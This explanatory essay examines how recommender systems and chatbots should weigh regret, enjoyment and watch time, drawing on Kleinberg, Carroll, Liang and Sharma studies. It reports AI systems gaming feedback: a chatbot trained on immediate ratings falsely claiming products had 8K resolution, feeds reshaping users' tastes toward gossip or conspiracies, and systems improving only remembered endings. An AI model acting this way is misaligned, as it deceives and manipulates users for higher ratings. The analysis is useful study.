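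Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, studies decisions people make for others. One case comes from a story by A. J. Liebling, in which an old circus clown blesses his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist whose treatment would change a patient's beliefs so that she later approved of it. Rawls thought her approval would be irrelevant. Howard thinks this goes too far, because all values have causes and a person may later have good reasons for the values she acquired. Parents who make a child take piano lessons also rely on approval that the lessons help to create.

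Her solution is to consider how the person would feel in every relevant future, including those in which she did something else. The father should have asked whether his son would also have been glad to grow up with unbroken legs. Howard and Harman disagree about another of Harman's cases, in which parents decide whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, because Howard does not accept Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf. The advantage of comparing futures is that nobody has to decide beforehand which life is better, since the comparison starts from the attitudes of the people concerned.

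In some decisions about time online, a person would prefer the same option whichever one she chose. A student choosing between an essay and an evening of videos, for example, will be glad if she writes the essay and will wish she had written it if she watches the videos. Harman discusses the principle that a person should do whatever she would prefer to have done either way, provided that the preference is reasonable, and leaves open whether it is true. Even if the principle has exceptions, the student's preference is strong evidence that writing the essay is in her interests in an ordinary case like this one, because one evening will hardly change who she is.

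Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend most of her free time over the next few years in an online game. If she does, she will probably make friends she is glad to have met, but the same is true if she joins a choir instead. Her gladness would be little help in choosing between them, so she has to compare them in other ways, such as how the evenings would feel and what they would leave time for. The same caution applies to someone who is happy to have watched gossip videos for years, since the videos may have given her the taste by which she now approves of them.

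Harman also excludes gladness that rests on misleading evidence. This exclusion matters more for feeds than for children. In the cold-water experiment, the students who wanted to repeat the longer trial would presumably have said they were content with it, but only because they were not thinking of the extra pain. Regret can fail the same test, as when someone greatly overestimates how long she scrolled, but it passes if she knows how long she scrolled and still wishes she had gone to bed.

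## How should a system that learns preferences use regret and enjoyment?

The student's phone records how long she watched on Instagram, and the service could also ask how she feels during the evening and what she thinks of it the next day. None of these measures her interests directly. Watch time includes both the videos she wanted to see and the ones she failed to stop watching. Her answer the next day depends on her opinion of phones as well as the value of the evening. A system that learns from either measure has to separate these influences or accept errors in its estimate of her interests.

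### A later rating with a penalty in it

Suppose that user $u$ gives video $i$, which is of kind $c$, the later rating

$$y_{ui} = v_{ui} - k_c - h_u + e_{ui}.$$

Here $v_{ui}$ is the video's true value to her, meaning what she would say if she knew all the facts. The penalty $k_c$ is what people subtract from every video of that kind because of the kind's reputation, $h_u$ is how harshly she judges in general, and $e_{ui}$ is random noise.

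If she rates two funny videos 4 and 3, both the penalty and her harshness cancel, and the first video was worth about one point more to her than the second. If she rates a funny video 4 and a documentary 5.5, her harshness still cancels but the penalties may not. Leaving noise aside, the funny video was worth more to her if

$$k_{\text{funny}} - k_{\text{doc}} > 1.5.$$

If a user's ratings carry a penalty of 2 for funny videos and she is not otherwise harsh, the true values are 6 for funny videos and 5.5 for documentaries, but her ratings of 4 and 5.5 put them in the wrong order. More ratings would not help, because averaging removes noise but not the penalty. With a typical noise of one point per rating, a hundred ratings of each kind of video would make a system almost certain of the wrong order.

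The system can't estimate the penalty from the ratings alone either, because every rating would stay the same if each funny video were worth one point more and the penalty were one point larger. It needs other evidence, such as ratings that people gave while watching.

The correction also fails if the penalty varies within a kind. Suppose a user is ashamed of prank videos but not of satire. She gives a 4 to a prank worth 7 to her, a penalty of 3, and a 5 to a satirical sketch worth 5.5, a penalty of 0.5. Adding the average penalty for funny videos to both ratings leaves the sketch wrongly ranked above the prank. The service could treat pranks and satire as separate kinds, but it would then have fewer ratings for each.

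The penalty could also grow with enjoyment, if people feel guiltiest about what they like most. If it were always half of a video's value, videos worth 8 and 6 would get 4 and 3. The system would rank them correctly but underestimate how much the user cares which one it shows her.

### Learning from watch time

A service that tries to avoid these problems by ignoring what people say and learning from what they watch could still harm them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this could happen even if the service were designed only to serve its users' welfare. The paper compares such a service to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

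In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self, and costs her $W$, the value of what she could have done instead. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Otherwise she is done, and any further videos are worth nothing to her. But each video also has a probability $p$ of appealing to her impulsive self, which then starts the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of videos in a session is

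$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the first term counts the videos she wanted and the second counts those she watched after she was done. The expected net value of the session is

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

She knows roughly how her visits turn out, so she stops opening the app if this value is negative.

If $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and, initially, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$, she watches five videos on average and gains 10 points. The service can lengthen her sessions either by holding her interest longer, which raises $q$, or by making the videos harder to stop watching, which raises $p$.

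| Average videos per session | Net value if interest lasts longer | Net value if videos are more moreish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 14 | 28 | 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 |

A service that measures only session length has only the data in the left-hand column, so it cannot tell which of the other two columns applies. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, sessions lengthen until they average 15 videos, and then the user quits the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero net value.

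Watch time can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, they may sit through a long series of instructional videos because they weren't offered a single short one that would have been enough. Watch time is a good guide when no content strongly tempts people to keep watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model assumes that the reflective self's judgment is right. It gives no value to a video that the student starts on impulse and laughs at, which presupposes that her enjoyment doesn't matter. If each extra video gave her half a point of pleasure, a session of nine videos would be worth 8 in the right-hand column instead of 6. The model also assumes that people can predict, on average, what a visit will be worth, which the Facebook users described earlier failed to do. People who make that mistake may keep returning to an app that is bad for them, so the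 service cannot rely on them to quit.

### Whose verdict should count?

A person's tastes can change while she uses a system, and the system may cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must go against either her earlier request or her current one.

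Let $R_\theta(x_t)$ be the rating that a person with tastes $\theta$ would give to $x_t$, which is what the system showed her on day $t$. Her tastes on that day are $\theta_t$, and the period lasts from day 1 to day $H$. The system could maximise any of these sums:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_1}(x_t).$$

The left-hand sum uses the verdict she gives on each day, as a system that learns from momentary enjoyment does. The middle sum uses her final verdict on everything that happened, which is close to learning from regret. The right-hand sum uses the verdict she would have given at the start, as when she sets a goal and the system holds her to it.

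Suppose a viewer rates a day of gossip videos −1 and a day of science videos +1. After three days of gossip, her tastes would change and she would rate gossip +3 and science −1. Science videos don't change her tastes. The table compares ten days of each.

| Whose verdict counts | Ten days of gossip | Ten days of science |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | −3 + 21 = 18 | 10 |
| Hers on the last day, about all ten | 30 | 10 |
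| Hers on the first day, about all ten | −10 | 10 |

Both momentary ratings and a final verdict give the system a reason to turn her into a gossip fan. The final verdict gives the stronger reason, because her earlier dislike doesn't count toward it. If the system planned only five days ahead, daily ratings would favour science by 5 to 3, but the final verdict would still favour gossip.

However, planning over shorter periods does not solve the problem in every case. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans ahead would avoid it.

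Relying on her first judgment protects this viewer, but the same rule would hold someone else to tastes she had good reason to give up. In another of their examples, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he changes his mind, it will even try to change it back.

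They compare eight ways of choosing whose verdict counts. Each can either reward influence that the person would object to or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the action to inaction. In the gossip example, neither feed passes, because the viewer's present self rejects gossip and her possible future self rejects science. A feed with gossip one day in three passes, because it is worth a third of a point a day to each self. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

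This test resembles Howard's comparison of futures, but it gives a veto to selves who may exist only because the system created them.

### X and "unregretted" time

The best-known attempt to use regret as a target is Elon Musk's. In December 2022, two months after buying Twitter, he posted that it would "strive to optimize unregretted user-minutes", according to LatestLY (2022). Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app* quotes a later post, dated to January 2025 by Mammoth Times (2025), that gave the goal as "unregretted user-seconds". Musk complained that the platform, by then called X, was promoting negative posts that increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent, and he announced a change to favour informative and entertaining posts.

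The posts set a goal but did not explain how X would measure regret. The nearest thing to a measurement was a poll on Musk's page, which asked whether people's feeds had improved over the past six months and mentioned unregretted minutes in the question. Gizmodo reported that 49.5 per cent of voters found their feeds better, 15.9 per cent the same and 38.2 per cent worse. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one is wrong. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about wasted time, because the poll asked for a general judgment of six months, and people who had left the platform in disgust were unlikely to vote.

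It is also hard to tell whether the goal ever affected the feed. A January headline in Fortune (2024) mentioned a new "user seconds" metric, without the word "unregretted" in its name. When X published code for its "For You" feed, Social Media Today presented it as a guide to how X tries to maximise engagement, but this was a journalist's description, not an analysis of the code. In June 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that X felt more aggressive than ever and that the algorithm encouraged this. According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), Musk replied that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm". This suggests he was not satisfied with the feed, but it does not show that optimising for unregretted time had failed, since X may never have done it.

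The goal has a flaw even if X could measure regret perfectly. Suppose that people spend ten minutes on one feed and regret it one time in ten, while they spend an hour on another and regret it every second time. The short feed gives 9 unregretted minutes per visit and the long one 30, so the target favours the feed that people regret five times as often. Regretted time has to count against the feed as well as being left out. If each regretted minute takes off $\lambda$, the short feed wins only when

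$$9 - \lambda > 30 - 30\lambda,$$

which requires $\lambda$ to be more than about 0.72.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows the same flaw. In the right-hand column of the table above, the user wants five videos per session in every row and would presumably regret the rest. Unregretted viewing is therefore the same in every row, although the net value falls from 10 to 0. The formula for net value suggests a better target, which adds $\bar v - W$ for each wanted video and subtracts $W$ for each unwanted one.

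### Feedback after the consequences

The same problem is easier to study in language models, because some of their advice turns out to be plainly right or wrong. Developers have commonly trained these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it is rating the outcome she expects. A model can therefore get a high rating by raising her expectations.

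Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop. A customer wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer. A larger language model played both the customer and the judge. In one version of the training, the judge rated the chatbot as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. In the other, the judge first learned whether the product met the customer's needs. They scored each outcome as −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid.

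When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the judge's satisfaction rose during training while this score fell. In one example, that chatbot falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each participant got a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

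| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the actual outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, but later ratings did. This is good evidence for waiting to collect ratings, although nobody spent their own money and Liang and colleagues had prepared the chatbots' replies in advance. It is also the most favourable case for using regret, because the buyers' regret came from learning a relevant fact rather than from a faded memory or a low opinion of shopping.

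A similar method for feeds would have a language model simulate the next morning, with its tiredness and unfinished essay, before a judge rated the evening. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. But if the simulated user of a feed merely repeated the common opinion that scrolling is a waste of time, training would build the penalty $k_c$ into the system without any real user having given those ratings.

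Ratings from real conversations also seem to change once people have acted on advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

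When there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them, however, they tended to rate the conversations poorly, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

But in another group of about 50, most people expressed no regret, even though they had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. The Decoder also reports that false beliefs were the exception to the fall in ratings. People can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed, so a system trained to avoid regret would have no reason to avoid mistakes that users never discover. Sharma and colleagues could also see regret only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they probably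 missed many cases in which people regretted a message later.

Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers is better and is used to train chatbots. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer more likely to weaken the user's judgment.

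### Asking better questions

Given the evidence that memories fade and that people make excuses soon after a session, it seems best to ask the next day, and about one session rather than social media in general. Showing people how long the session lasted would also prevent regret based on a wrong guess about its length.

A service can correct for harsh raters by subtracting each user's average rating from all her ratings. This is safe when the ratings are used only to rank videos for her, but it is a mistake when the question is whether the service is good for her at all, because someone who rates every evening badly may be a harsh judge or may be having bad evenings.

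Correcting for the kind of content is riskier still, since part of the penalty may be deserved. A person may mark down funny videos because they kept her from sleeping or from writing an essay. Comparing busy evenings with free ones, as with guilt, would help separate such reasons from prejudice. Suppose her later ratings fall below her enjoyment at the time by 2.3 points more for funny videos than for documentaries when she has work to do, and by 0.8 points more when she is free. Prejudice could account for the 0.8, while the other 1.5 seems to come from the neglected work.

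If the service added back the whole 2.3, the funny video from the first example would rise from 4 to 6.3 and overtake the documentary's 5.5. If the service added only 0.8, the video would reach 4.8 and the documentary would stay ahead, at least on evenings when she has work to do. The method is imperfect because a documentary can have lasting benefits on a free evening too, and the 0.8 would then include some of them.

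The service could also ask people what else they might do with their time, which momentary ratings leave out. Because people may exaggerate the value of the alternative after a bad evening, it would be better to ask at the start of a session, and to estimate that value from their own ratings of evenings when they chose that alternative instead.

### Using a few answers to interpret many clicks

Kuaishou's questionnaires showed that users answer too few questions for a service to rely on answers alone. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using the answers to check where watch time can be trusted. The service can keep learning from watch time if changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied in surveys, but should rely on it less if those changes make people less satisfied.

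Regret can help a service adjust watch time for how hard people find it to stop watching. The service could ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch and compare the answer with how many they watched. In the model, the difference is $p/(1-p)$ on average, so if people wanted five and watched nine, then $p/(1-p) = 4$ and $p = 0.8$. The service could estimate $p$ separately for gossip and science videos, then discount watch time more for the kind that people find harder to stop watching. In practice the estimate would be rougher, because people who feel bad about a session may understate how much they had wanted to watch.

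Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising regretted time, since a user who never opens the app has none. If content that makes people want to keep watching is also more valuable, some regretted viewing may be worth accepting.

Behaviour can also provide clues, if the service looks beyond session length. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that people find the app hard to leave and are learning to avoid it. A service could also suggest a break. People who still want to watch will carry on, while those watching on impulse get a chance to stop, so a feed that many people leave at that point is probably moreish. Conversely, if switching on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

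Users can also tell the service what they want by setting goals, such as half an hour a day or no videos after ten. Goals don't depend on memory, and people set them outside a session. But a goal reflects what the user wanted earlier, so it has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues describe. A student who set a strict limit during her exams may not want it in the holidays. A sensible compromise would be to let goals expire after a month unless she renews them, and to let her change them at any time with effect from the next day, so that she can't lift a limit just to watch the next video. People may also set goals because they feel they should, so a limit can include the same penalty as a later rating.

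### Improving only the ending

A system that learns to raise people's later ratings may do so without giving them a better time. If memory followed the peak-end rule exactly, the easiest way would be to improve the last few minutes. The table shows three sessions, each divided into five equal blocks rated from 0 (neutral) to 10.

| Session | Ratings | Sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 |
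| Dull, with an excellent ending | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Good throughout | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |

A system that maximised the peak-end score would choose the dull session with the excellent ending, although the viewer would enjoy the good session 50% more. A good ending probably improves later ratings by less than the score implies, because average feelings predict those ratings about as well as the peak and the end do. Users also decide when to leave, so the service would have to guess when someone was about to go and save its best video for that moment. The viewer might then stay to watch more, which would make the tactic attractive to a company that also wants longer sessions.

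An app could reduce regret in similar ways. People often regret a session when they see how long it lasted, so the app could hide the clock. It could also reassure them that everyone needs to switch off sometimes, much as Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant soothing Alice's worries about her health because that satisfies her more than nagging does. The reassurance would relieve some people of groundless guilt, but it would also remove the feeling that might have sent others to bed.

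A system trained on users' later ratings could learn to make them remember an evening more favorably without improving the evening itself. To detect this, a service could ask a small random sample of users how they feel during a session, ask another sample the next day about their sleep and unfinished plans, and keep both sets of answers out of the training data. If later ratings rose while these answers stayed the same or got worse, the system would probably have learned to improve only users' memories.
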